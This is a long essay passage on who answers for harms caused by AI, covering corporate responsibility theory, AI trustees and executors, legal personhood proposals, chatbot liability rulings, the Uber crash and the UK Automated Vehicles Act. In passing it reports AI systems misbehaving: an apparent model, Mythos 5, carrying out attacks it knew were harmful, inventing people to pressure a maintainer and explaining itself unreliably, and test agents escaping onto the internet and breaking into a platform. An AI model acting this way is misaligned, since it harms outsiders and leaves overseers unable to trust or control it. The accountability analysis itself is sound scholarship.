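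This is a good reason to think that a company's judgements are not just a summary of its directors' judgements, but a weaker reason to think that the directors are blameless when the company gets something wrong. If the ship sank, most of us would ask each director why they had let passengers board a ship they believed was unsafe. Bhargava and Velasquez quote Pettit's point that individuals are often "blamelessly ignorant" of how their contributions affect the company. That point fits large organisations better, where a clerk may never see what happens to a form.

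### List's licence for high-stakes AI

List adapts Pettit's conditions and applies them to AI as well as companies. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and respond appropriately to those judgements, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and have control over which option it takes. List assumes that, perhaps with some fine-tuning, these conditions are necessary and sufficient.

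Companies can meet these conditions by having procedures for making and acting on moral judgements, and many have ethics committees and compliance departments. Outsiders can then challenge a decision and get a reasoned reply, which is what Pettit means by calling a company "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't be conversable too, and suggests that companies are already a kind of artificial intelligence, made of people instead of circuits.

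List proposes that regulators allow a company to operate in a high-stakes field only if it can show that its procedures make it fit to be held responsible. The company might also need enough assets or insurance to pay fines and compensation. An AI system would need a licence on similar terms, or its owners could get one if legal representatives took on full responsibility for what the system did.

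List suggests strict liability where building a moral agent is unrealistic, so that the owner or operator pays for harm even if nobody was at fault. This is meant to stop people from delegating a risky decision to a machine and then escaping the consequences by saying "the algorithm did it".

Regulators would find it hard to apply the main test. They could examine a system's moral judgements, but List also requires it to respond to those judgements, and Mythos 5 went ahead with attacks that it often said, when asked, would harm a real person. Most applicants would probably prefer the alternative, since finding a company with money is easier than proving that a machine is a moral agent. That would get victims paid, but it would leave open whether the AI itself was accountable. It also resembles the unfairness that worried Sparrow, where an officer answers for a choice the officer didn't control,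 though it is less unfair to representatives who agreed in advance, at least if they only have to pay.

### Companies are made of people

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that the precedent doesn't apply to AI. A company consists of people and can act only through them, but neither is true of an AI system. Their example is a racist programmer who writes software for approving mortgages and later gives up racism. The software goes on discriminating, whereas if every member of a racist organisation had the same change of heart, they would start getting rid of its racist policies.

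This difference affects Pettit's reasons for blaming companies. Pettit thinks holding a whole company responsible encourages shareholders to monitor the managers. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that an AI system has no members to encourage. They also endorse John Hasnas's objection that holding a company responsible is collective punishment, because it punishes people for things they had no part in. The objection is stronger for a cleaner who loses a job because a court has fined the company than for shareholders, who chose to invest and hoped to profit.

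Pettit also worries that if nobody could blame companies, people would set them up to do harm for which no individual was fully responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that anyone who did this would be responsible for the scheme. That is true, but the ferry company wasn't founded to do harm. Bhargava and Velasquez also reply that a bad event doesn't come with a fixed amount of responsibility that we must assign to someone. List agrees that the need to fill a gap isn't enough to justify blame, since we can't blame a hurricane for enormous damage even when no human is to blame.

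Bhargava and Velasquez go further and doubt that companies are responsible, even if companies have beliefs and intentions. If some of a company's members are to blame for an act, they argue, the company has an excuse, because it had to do what its members made it do. They compare the company to someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has tampered with. If none of the members is to blame, we still need to know how the company's own attitudes led to the act. A mafia boss who plans to murder a rival hasn't murdered him if the boss's toddler picks up a loaded gun and shoots the rival first.

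The ferry case suggests a reply to both points. A company's rules also direct the members who make it act. A captain who joined the company in 1986 would have found the standing orders already in force, and sailed without checking the doors because of them. This looks like the causal link missing from the mafia case, since the company's way of doing things led fairly directly to an open door. The members are also more like parts of a brain than like an outsider who tampers with it, and people aren't usually excused because their own neurons caused what they did.

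Another complaint is that defenders of corporate responsibility cannot explain when a company should be excused. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine that a foreign government's mole caused an oil company's spill. The company is plainly not responsible, but they think these defenders cannot say why. Pettit's second and third conditions seem to explain it, since the company neither knew about the mole nor controlled what the mole did. Similarly, under the 2007 Act, sabotage wouldn't make the company guilty unless grossly bad management had allowed it.

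So Bhargava and Velasquez probably don't show that companies cannot be responsible. Even if they did, their argument might be weaker against AI. They say that an autonomous system avoids some of the problems they find with companies, because it doesn't act through its programmers. They leave open whether an AI system could be responsible, and they advise anyone who thinks it could be to argue for that directly.

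### Who feels the fine

Bhargava and Velasquez's simplest objection seems to be their best. They ask what it would mean to hold a self-driving car responsible for killing someone. Punishing the car by infecting it with a virus would be about as useful as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. But when a court fines a company, people feel the loss, usually the shareholders.

But the shareholders are not the company, so if only something that suffers can be punished, a fine on P&O European Ferries would have punished its owners, and the company would have been no better a target than the car. Anyone who thinks companies are accountable must either deny that the target of punishment has to suffer or find something in the company that can take the place of suffering. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess take the second option, arguing that some companies can have their own equivalents of guilt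 and indignation.

A defender who thinks suffering is unnecessary can point to fines, which leave a company with less money and lead its managers to change their plans to avoid paying again. An AI system that owned assets could respond the same way, like the robot bomber that wants to keep its wages.

That reply is reasonable, but it leaves out why companies respond to fines so reliably. Their managers want to keep their jobs, bonuses and good names, and some are ashamed when people die. Nobody had to design these motives. An AI system would care about its assets only because developers had built or trained it to, and whoever controlled the training could remove that concern, after which a fine would no longer influence the system.

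A similar problem arises with moral reasons. A reviewer suggested to List that a company may be able to respond to such reasons only because its members can, and an AI system has no members. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds, by whatever means, and that an AI system would just need a different mechanism. His reply shows that lacking human members doesn't rule AI out by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the mechanism. When the ferry company finally fitted the warning lights, the people who decided to do so had presumably been horrified by the deaths.

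This leaves room for a position between the two views. Someone who agrees with Véliz that moral understanding requires feeling can accept that companies are responsible, because they contain people who feel, and still deny that an AI system could be. The ferry case can't refute this position, since the company had people in it. But it does count against the simpler claim that an accountable actor must itself be able to suffer, unless companies are never accountable.

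### What the precedent proves

The legal precedent shows that an actor can be guilty of a serious crime without having a body or feelings, and that prosecutors no longer have to find a guilty human behind the actor. A legislature that wanted to make AI systems liable could cite this. Bhargava and Velasquez accept the legal point but think it shows very little about morality, because the law can treat anything as responsible. In past centuries it attributed crimes to pigs, rats and snails, which doesn't show that these animals are moral agents.

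Unlike a snail put on trial, a company can explain its decisions, dispute the charge, pay compensation and change the way it works. These abilities meet most of Bovens's definition of accountability, and an AI system might acquire some of them by reasoning better. But a company has them because people speak, decide and pay on its behalf, so we cannot infer from its example whether something with no people in it could be morally accountable.

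Under the 2007 Act, prosecutors no longer need to prove an individual guilty, but they must still show that senior management played a substantial part in the failure. The Act defines senior management as "the persons who play significant roles" in running the organisation. If software made all the decisions at a ferry company, as it might in the AI-run companies proposed in Argentina and Delaware, there might be no such persons. A prosecution could then fail no matter how badly the software had run the ships.

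## An AI as trustee or executor

A trustee legally owns property but must use it for the benefit of someone else, called the beneficiary. The person who sets up the trust, called the settlor, transfers the property to the trustee. For example, a grandparent might leave money in trust for a grandchild who is still at school. An executor has a similar but shorter job: collecting a dead person's property, paying the debts and distributing the rest as the will directs. Both roles carry strict duties, which courts have enforced for centuries.

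Companies often serve as trustees, but they have people who can speak, decide and pay. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether a computer program could serve as a trustee by itself. Solum hoped this question would be more productive than the old argument about whether machines can really think, because a court has to ask what practical difference the answer makes.

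Solum imagines the change happening gradually. At first a program buys shares, sends out payments and files tax returns, while a human trustee makes the important decisions. Then the program becomes a better investor than people, and settlors start requiring their trustees to follow its advice. One human can now look after tens of thousands of trusts, mostly by signing what the program has prepared. Eventually a settlor names the program as trustee, because human trustees charge fees, overrule good advice and sometimes steal. Albania's government seems to have had a similar motive in 2025. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, it claimed to have made an AI agent its minister for public procurement as part of anti-corruption reforms.

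Solum considers two objections to an AI trustee. The judgement objection is that a program couldn't make the decisions the job requires. The responsibility objection is that it couldn't compensate the beneficiary or be punished if it failed. Better reasoning could plainly help with judgement, but whether it could help with responsibility is much less clear.

### Imperial Russian bonds

The Restatement of Trusts, a standard American reference work, describes a settlor who orders a trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After a revolution, the bonds become worthless. A court would tell the trustee to stop buying them, because following the instruction would now defeat its purpose. Solum imagines a program that keeps buying the bonds and treats their low price as an advantage.

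Being fair to every beneficiary is also difficult. A trust may pay its income to a widow for life and then pass what is left to her children. If she suddenly needs expensive medical care, the trustee could switch to investments that pay more now but grow less, which would leave less for her children. The law requires the trustee to be impartial but gives no formula for it. A trustee may also have to decide whether to settle a lawsuit, or notice that its own lawyers are running up their fees.

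In 1992 Solum saw no immediate prospect of machines that could cope with this sort of novelty. Such machines are much closer now, and a current model would probably notice a revolution. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that leading AI systems can already reason with some reliability about laws written in ordinary language, and can look up statutes and cases as these change.

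Impartiality may take longer to achieve. Wasson and colleagues found that swapping the order of two wrongs often changed how models ranked them. A trustee would fail in its duty if its decision depended on whether the widow or the children came first in the file. But human trustees aren't perfectly consistent either, and Solum notes that courts usually let such a decision stand if the trustee made it in good faith. Better models could probably overcome the judgement objection.

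Until they do, a trust could name a human to take over when something unexpected happens. Solum argues that this would not make the human the real trustee. In his example, a friend agrees to manage a simple trust on the understanding that a new trustee will step in if anyone sues. If nobody ever sues, it would be odd to say that some unknown lawyer had been the trustee all along. This is a good argument that the AI does the job, but it doesn't settle who should be accountable for it. If the AI has already lost the money by the time the substitute arrives, the substitute had no part in the loss and could fairly refuse the blame.

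### What insurance can't cover

An AI with good judgement could still make a mistake. Solum replies to the responsibility objection that the AI could take out insurance. A trustee must use reasonable care and skill, and must make good the loss if it doesn't. That rule is mainly meant to compensate the beneficiary, and an insurer's money does this as well as a trustee's. Solum thinks an AI might even be cheaper to insure than a person. If a software defect caused the loss, the manufacturer might also be liable.

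Solum concedes that insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing and can't replace a prison sentence. But the program he imagines can't steal, so there would be nothing to deter, and its honesty would be a reason to prefer it to a human.

This part of the argument is weaker now than when it was made. A footnote already conceded that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information from other AI systems. Mythos 5 has since invented people to pressure a software maintainer, which shows that the worry was reasonable. A program too simple to commit fraud would probably also be too simple to deal with the Russian bonds, so an AI clever enough to meet the judgement objection makes the responsibility objection more serious.

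Whether it makes sense to punish an AI trustee depends largely on what punishment is for, as with Sparrow's bomber. Solum could not make sense of the idea that a trust program deserves to be punished, and doubted that punishing one would teach human trustees anything about their duties. But punishing companies raises some of the same difficulties, and Solum does not pursue the question further.

In another footnote, Solum considers whether we have a duty not to steal only because we can be tempted to steal. If so, a program that nothing could tempt would have no duties in the ordinary moral sense, and it might be better to create a new legal category for it. Solum does not commit himself to this view, which would also imply that God has no moral duties.

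### An executor with nobody behind it

In Solum's story, a company owns the trust program, so the beneficiary at least knows whom to contact. An AI executor might have no one responsible for it, because the person who chose it is dead by the time it starts work. Suppose someone sets up an AI agent, gives it an account to pay for its own servers, and names it as executor in their will. The agent hands the whole estate to the heirs and overlooks a debt to a builder. A human executor who did this might have to pay the builder personally.

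*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* discusses a similar agent, one that earns enough to keep itself running, outlives its owner and then causes harm. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities assign to solve practical problems, and advises against asking whether such an agent is really a person. It argues that communities can split the bundle, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that someone can have the right to use land without the right to sell it. Similarly, an AI could be open to sanctions without having a vote, and could make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

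The paper cites a precedent from maritime law. If a ship does damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim, whether or not anyone believes the ship has a mind. A court could likewise seize the money an AI agent works with, or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a register, so that people could find it and take action against it.

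If the executor had its own money, this would get the builder paid, which is probably all the builder wants. Arresting the software is less convincing. Arresting a ship gives its owner a strong reason to turn up and settle the claim, because the ship is valuable and can be in only one place. Software can be in many places at once, and this agent has no owner.

A simpler rule would require every AI to have a human or company as its sponsor. The paper predicts that this would fail, because owners die or hide, and those who can be found may say that they couldn't foresee what their AI would do. That is a real problem with agents already running on the internet outside anyone's control. But a court appointing an executor could refuse any AI without a solvent sponsor, as it can refuse an unsuitable human.

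Supporters of the personhood argument may feel that the paper answers a different question from theirs, since it explains when it would be useful to treat an AI as accountable and they want to know when it would be fitting. The pragmatist answers that there is no further fact about persons to discover. That is harder to accept on behalf of the families of soldiers killed while surrendering than on behalf of an unpaid builder.

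### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law treat highly capable AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have any rights. The law would have to recognise some actions as the agent's own and impose duties that those actions could breach.

Small children have rights but few duties, because they can't yet reason well about other people's rights and adjust their behaviour to respect them. An AI agent could have duties without rights. If it can read a law and comply with it, it has the ability that duties require, whether or not it has interests of its own to protect. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that we should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could sense that someone was about to use it for murder, and could pull in its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

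This is close to the capability view, applied to legal duties. Many such duties depend on what someone intended, and critics say an AI can't intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is arguably, in large part, a plan or disposition to bring something about, and that a system could have one without feelings.

The historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention for completeness and reject as a model. Enslaved people were entitled to the rights the law denied them. The same objection would apply to the proposal if AI systems turned out to have interests that mattered, a possibility O'Keefe and colleagues leave open.

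According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the most significant attribute of legal personhood is the capacity to enforce meaningful consequences for breaching an obligation. An agent with no rights owns nothing that a court could take. O'Keefe and colleagues would address this problem by also requiring developers and users to make sure their agents follow the law.

Giving legal duties to the AI may make it easier to hold those people liable. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and some scholars would apply the same rule to AI agents. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the rule applies only if the employee did something legally wrong. If an AI trustee has no legal duties, it can't break one, so the firm that runs it isn't liable under this rule.

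A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe thinks this comparison will get harder as AI agents start doing things that no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or handing tasks to copies of themselves. But comparing an AI with a careful human trustee would still work quite well for an ordinary investment decision.

### Persons who might feel nothing

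A defender of the personhood argument could accept all of these proposals and still say that no AI is a person in the sense that matters. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) question whether this will stay true. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's definition of a person as anyone with two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form a view of what is worth pursuing in life, revise it and live by it. Rawls held that everyone with both powers, and no one else, counts as an equal member of society in questions of political justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires feeling, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person.

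If they are right, the distinction between being a person and merely being capable starts to break down. Premise 3 of the personhood argument is that better moral reasoning gives an AI none of the relevant properties of persons, but on Rawls's account the ability to reason and act morally is a large part of being a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that current systems have the two powers, and they think developers would have to build them into future systems deliberately. The powers also have to last. A copy of a model that runs for a few minutes might conceivably feel something, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

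The second power is a problem for anyone who hopes that better moral reasoning will be enough, because an AI trustee could reason very well about fairness between the widow and her children while wanting nothing for itself. That might even make it a better trustee, since trustees are supposed to put their own interests aside. A court could sanction an AI that had projects of its own, even if it felt nothing, because cutting its fees or removing it from office would set those projects back. But those projects would also give it a reason to steal the grandchild's money, and Solum's settlor chose a program partly to avoid theft.

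Rawls's account also addresses a slightly different question, which is who can make claims on other people as an equal. Accountability is about the claims other people can make on you. The two normally go together in adults, and anyone with a sense of justice could presumably understand and accept a beneficiary's complaint. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't want to extend human rights and responsibilities unchanged to artificial persons, who would differ from us in their identity over time and in what they need to keep existing. They tentatively prefer to accept such systems as persons and rethink what each kind of person owes the other. An artificial person might therefore be accountable, but in a different way from a human trustee.

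### The case for requiring consciousness

One could resist this conclusion by adding feeling to the definition of a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that Rawls designed the definition to avoid doctrines about the mind that reasonable citizens can reject. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think such doctrines can't be avoided. They distinguish natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights for practical convenience. They trace the distinction to a 1250 commentary in which Pope Innocent IV allowed that a monastery could have certain rights, but held that these differed in kind from a human being's because a monastery has no soul.

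Hoel and Aguirre argue that an AI would be a natural person only if it had a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strongly good and bad experiences. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all. They argue that even if these systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, and that running leading systems as swarms makes this problem worse. Better ethical reasoning wouldn't change any of this, so premise 3 is secure if accountability requires natural personhood.

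But accountability probably does not require consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre defend the condition on the ground that we recognise human beings as persons because each of us is a lasting subject who can be happy or suffer. This is a good reason to require consciousness for the right not to be tortured, but a weaker reason to require it for owing a duty to a beneficiary, since corporate trustees already owe such duties. A court would also struggle to apply the condition because, as Alexander and Simon note, researchers have no universally accepted indicators of consciousness.

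Hoel and Aguirre make an argument that is harder to dismiss. They expect almost any rights for AI, including those it would gain by running a company, to lead to further rights until humans lose control. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) gives the example of voting. AI systems can copy themselves, so if they could vote, they would soon outvote everyone else.

Giving AI duties without rights may not avoid this problem. O'Keefe accepts that once the law recognises an AI as having duties, it becomes easier to give it rights, but counts this as an advantage because it keeps that option open. Hoel and Aguirre would rather rule it out. To prevent anyone from using an AI as a shield against liability, they want natural persons to control AI systems, with a register of the systems and records of their decisions that a human can read in court.

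The two papers disagree about the role of feeling but agree that a person must persist over time. A trust for a small child may run for twenty years, but a developer may replace the model serving as trustee within months.

### A careless investment

Suppose a grandparent leaves $500,000 in trust for a grandchild's education and names an AI as trustee. A trust company owns the AI, which manages 10,000 trusts. The AI puts $300,000 of the grandchild's fund into the bonds of a single property developer because they pay high interest. It doesn't check the developer's accounts, which show that the business is running out of money. The developer goes bankrupt and the trust gets back only $60,000, a loss of $240,000. A careful trustee would have read the accounts and spread the money across several investments. If a human trustee had been this careless, the same person would have to explain the loss,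 pay for it and probably give up the job.

The AI can do much of the explaining. It can say what it read, what it skipped and why the bonds looked attractive, and the grandchild's lawyers can question it for as long as they like. Better reasoning helps most here, if the explanation is true. Mythos 5's explanation of its attack was unreliable, so a court would want the company's records too. Someone at the company would also have to explain why the company let a program put more than half of a child's money into one investment without a second check.

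The AI can't compensate the grandchild, because the only money it holds is the trust's, which is already the grandchild's. So the insurer pays, as Solum suggested. If one trust in the 10,000 loses this much each year, covering the loss costs only $24 per trust. But this assumes that the mistakes happen one at a time. The same program runs all the trusts, and if they were all the same size and it made the same investment for each, the total loss would be $2.4 billion. Few insurers would want to cover that much, so an AI trustee may be harder to insure than Solum expected.

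If the insurance runs out, the grandchild can turn to the trust company. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, the AI would have broken its own duty of care, so a court could hold the company liable as if it were the AI's employer. The grandchild might also have a claim against the AI's developer if the software was defective. If the company had vanished, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* would let the court take any funds the AI itself held.

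Courts can also cut a careless trustee's pay or remove the trustee from office. Cutting the AI's fee would penalize the company that collects it. Removing the AI would protect the grandchild from a second bad investment, and a human or another company could take over. A human trustee would lose income and reputation by being removed, but the AI would lose nothing it is known to care about. It would also go on managing the other 9,999 trusts with the same weakness.

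A sensible regulator would therefore suspend the program everywhere until the company had fixed it. This might be possible even if the AI were a person. Alexander and Simon argue that American law could allow the authorities to switch off an AI with a natural person's rights for safety reasons, as long as they stored it so that it could be restarted. Their argument concerns much greater dangers than a bad bond, but removing an AI as trustee is also much milder than switching it off.

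The grandchild gets an explanation, the money and a new trustee, which is about as much as a court would provide after a careless investment. The result could be much worse if the AI had acted deliberately. Suppose it knew the developer was failing and bought the bonds anyway, to prop up the price for other trusts that already held them. The insurer might refuse to pay because the loss was intentional. If nobody at the company knew or had reason to suspect what the AI was doing, a prosecutor might have no human to charge with fraud, and the AI would still face nothing worse than removal as trustee.

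## An airline's chatbot and self-driving cars: how existing law finds someone to answer

The AI trustee is hypothetical, but courts have already decided who answers when a chatbot misinforms a customer, and the British Parliament has legislated on who will answer when a car drives itself. Both assigned responsibility without working out what sort of thing the machine was. This poses a difficulty for the capability view and the personhood argument, which both rest on the assumption that sometimes there is nobody suitable to hold responsible.

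### A refund on a funeral flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot there about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought a ticket out and later a ticket back, together costing about C$1,640. The airline then refused a refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with that policy.

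Moffatt sued the airline for negligent misrepresentation in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

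Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are his paraphrase, though people often quote them as the airline's own. He called the argument remarkable. He wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

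The airline's argument would probably have failed even if a human clerk had made the mistake, since Air Canada would have owed the same refund. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) proposes a general rule that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Under that rule, the airline would remain responsible even if its chatbot reasoned better, just as it would if it hired a cleverer clerk.

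The decision is a weak precedent. It binds no other court, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada gave Rivers no information about how its chatbot worked. He still found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care. An airline that had tested a much better chatbot on thousands of questions could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and might win. The hospital that waited for proof of moral competence presents the same problem, with more money at stake.

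### Two German rulings

German courts have since heard fuller versions of the same defence. The managing directors of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website stated in three separate answers that they were medical specialists. Neither had completed specialist training, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company.

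Aesthetify replied that its chatbot generated answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind any particular answer. It said nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the mistake. Apart from the legal vocabulary, this argument is much like Matthias's.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company in May 2026. The judges accepted that no human had decided on the individual answers, but the company had chosen to run the chatbot and could limit what it did. After the complaint, the company had quickly added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that removed the German word for a specialist doctor. The judges took this as proof that it had enough control from the start. They treated the chatbot as a technical means of talking to patients rather than a third party.

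The inference from the repair seems hasty. People can block a mistake they have seen, but Matthias was worried about mistakes that nobody has seen yet, and a word filter would not have stopped Mythos 5 from inventing people. The judges' alternative argument was better. They said that even if the company had owed only a duty of care, it should have expected patients to ask whether the doctors were specialists and known that a chatbot might make up the answer. They did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

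The court threatened the company with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, or detention of its managing directors for up to six months. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two doctors as responsible for the chatbot, but the judgment is against their company, and they would face detention only if the company disobeyed. The court could therefore detain someone if a fine failed, although neither doctor wrote the false answers. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the judgment isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

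Later that month a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. In LG München I (2026), a publishing house complained that an overview had linked it to scams by confusing it with other companies. Google answered that it only displayed other people's information, so it had to act only once someone pointed out an obvious violation. The judges held that the overviews are Google's own content, so Google can't rely on the protection European law gives to search engines.

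Security Management (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. It also reports that the court denied the overview the protection a person's opinion might get, because an algorithm had produced it. So Google has to answer for the overview as its own content but can't defend it as its own opinion. This may be a sensible way to protect people from false statements, but it doesn't seem to be a finding about who really made the statement.

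### A defence that California has banned

By June 2026, DLA Piper could find no similar ruling in the United States, but California had already passed a law. Under its *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law's sponsor called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

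California's law may be less powerful than it sounds. Defendants can still bring evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and who else was at fault. The manufacturer in Matthias's example could therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what the lift would learn, without claiming that the lift acted by itself.

A much bigger case than Moffatt's may show how far the argument goes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that 700 agents took part. No court has ruled on the claim. The defendant was easy to identify, but proving that it was careless may be harder. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When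 AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. List's strict liability would avoid this problem by making the company pay regardless of fault.

The excuse that nobody could have foreseen the harm also gets weaker each time a similar harm occurs. The first company whose agents attack a stranger during a test may honestly be surprised, but after several such incidents in one summer, the next company would have trouble claiming that it was.

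All these defendants could be found and could pay. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, at Harvard, start from this fact. As Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, as medieval English law did with dogs and their wild relatives. In their scheme, New York City's business chatbot, which told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, counts as a Pomeranian because it does limited harm and has an obvious owner. A self-driving car is a pit bull, dangerous but owned. An open model that thousands of strangers have copied and altered is a fox. Wolves, which medieval communities killed because there was nobody to sue, stand for powerful agents that earn their own money and are no longer under anyone's control.

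Existing law works well for AI systems that have an owner to hold responsible. That includes Solum's trust program as long as a company owns it, but the self-funding executor from the previous case looks much more like a system with no owner, and none of these rulings would help the unpaid builder.

### A death in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. But a camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down shortly before the crash, and a television show was streaming on a phone.

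The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. Its software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The board gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision among the contributing factors.

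In 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez became what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the startled pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, though automation had left them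 with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Vasquez bore some of the blame, because watching the road was the whole job and an attentive driver might well have stopped in time. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and Uber left one person to do this alone, at night, on a route the car had driven many times. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, which is about government offices, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility drains away, result from decisions about the design of the technology and the institution and are not an unavoidable effect of AI. Their argument applies here too, and it implies that the people who designed Vasquez's job have a good deal to answer for.

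A court convicted someone in Arizona, so there was no accountability gap there if the term means a harm for which nobody answers. But the conviction seems the wrong thing to take comfort in, because a court can hold whoever was nearest to the harm responsible, and the people who made the larger decisions then have less reason to explain themselves.

Making a self-driving car more reliable can increase its operator's legal risk. Operators stay alert when the car makes a mistake every ten minutes, but their attention wanders when it makes one every few months, and a prosecutor can still charge them for not braking. Their risk falls only if the car becomes good enough that the law no longer requires anyone to watch it.

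### The person in the seat and the company behind the car

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets that point. To pass its self-driving test, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road in case they need to take over immediately. The government must judge this by published safety principles, which must aim for such cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and for Britain's roads to be safer overall than they would be without them.

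When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat becomes its "user-in-charge". The UK Parliament exempted users-in-charge from offences that arise from the way the car drives. Suppose someone is reading a novel while the car takes them along a motorway, and it runs into the back of a van. They haven't committed a driving offence, even though they would have seen the van if they had looked up.

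The exemption lapses if the car asks the user to take over and the user doesn't do so within a set period. The period must be long enough for the user to get ready, and the car must cope safely if the user fails to respond. If it doesn't, the user is still exempt. The user is also exempt if the car hands back control just as it is about to hit something, unless their own driving falls below the standard of a careful driver. These rules look like a deliberate attempt to avoid a moral crumple zone. Users can still commit offences connected with their own condition, such as being drunk, and they lose the exemption if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't.

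An "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, has the duty to keep the car safe and must be of good repute and good financial standing. If no one is in a position to drive, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The government can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation, for instance if the car has committed a traffic infraction. It can also order the company to hand over documents, or to send someone who has done paid work for the company to answer questions.

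This is close to Bovens's definition of accountability, with the government as the forum. The company has to explain what its car did, and officials can question its staff and impose consequences. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* lists compliance notices, fines and the loss of a licence, as well as criminal liability in some cases, such as when false safety information leads to a death. None of this requires the car to understand the accident. Records of what it detected would be useful, but the company's engineers would do the explaining.

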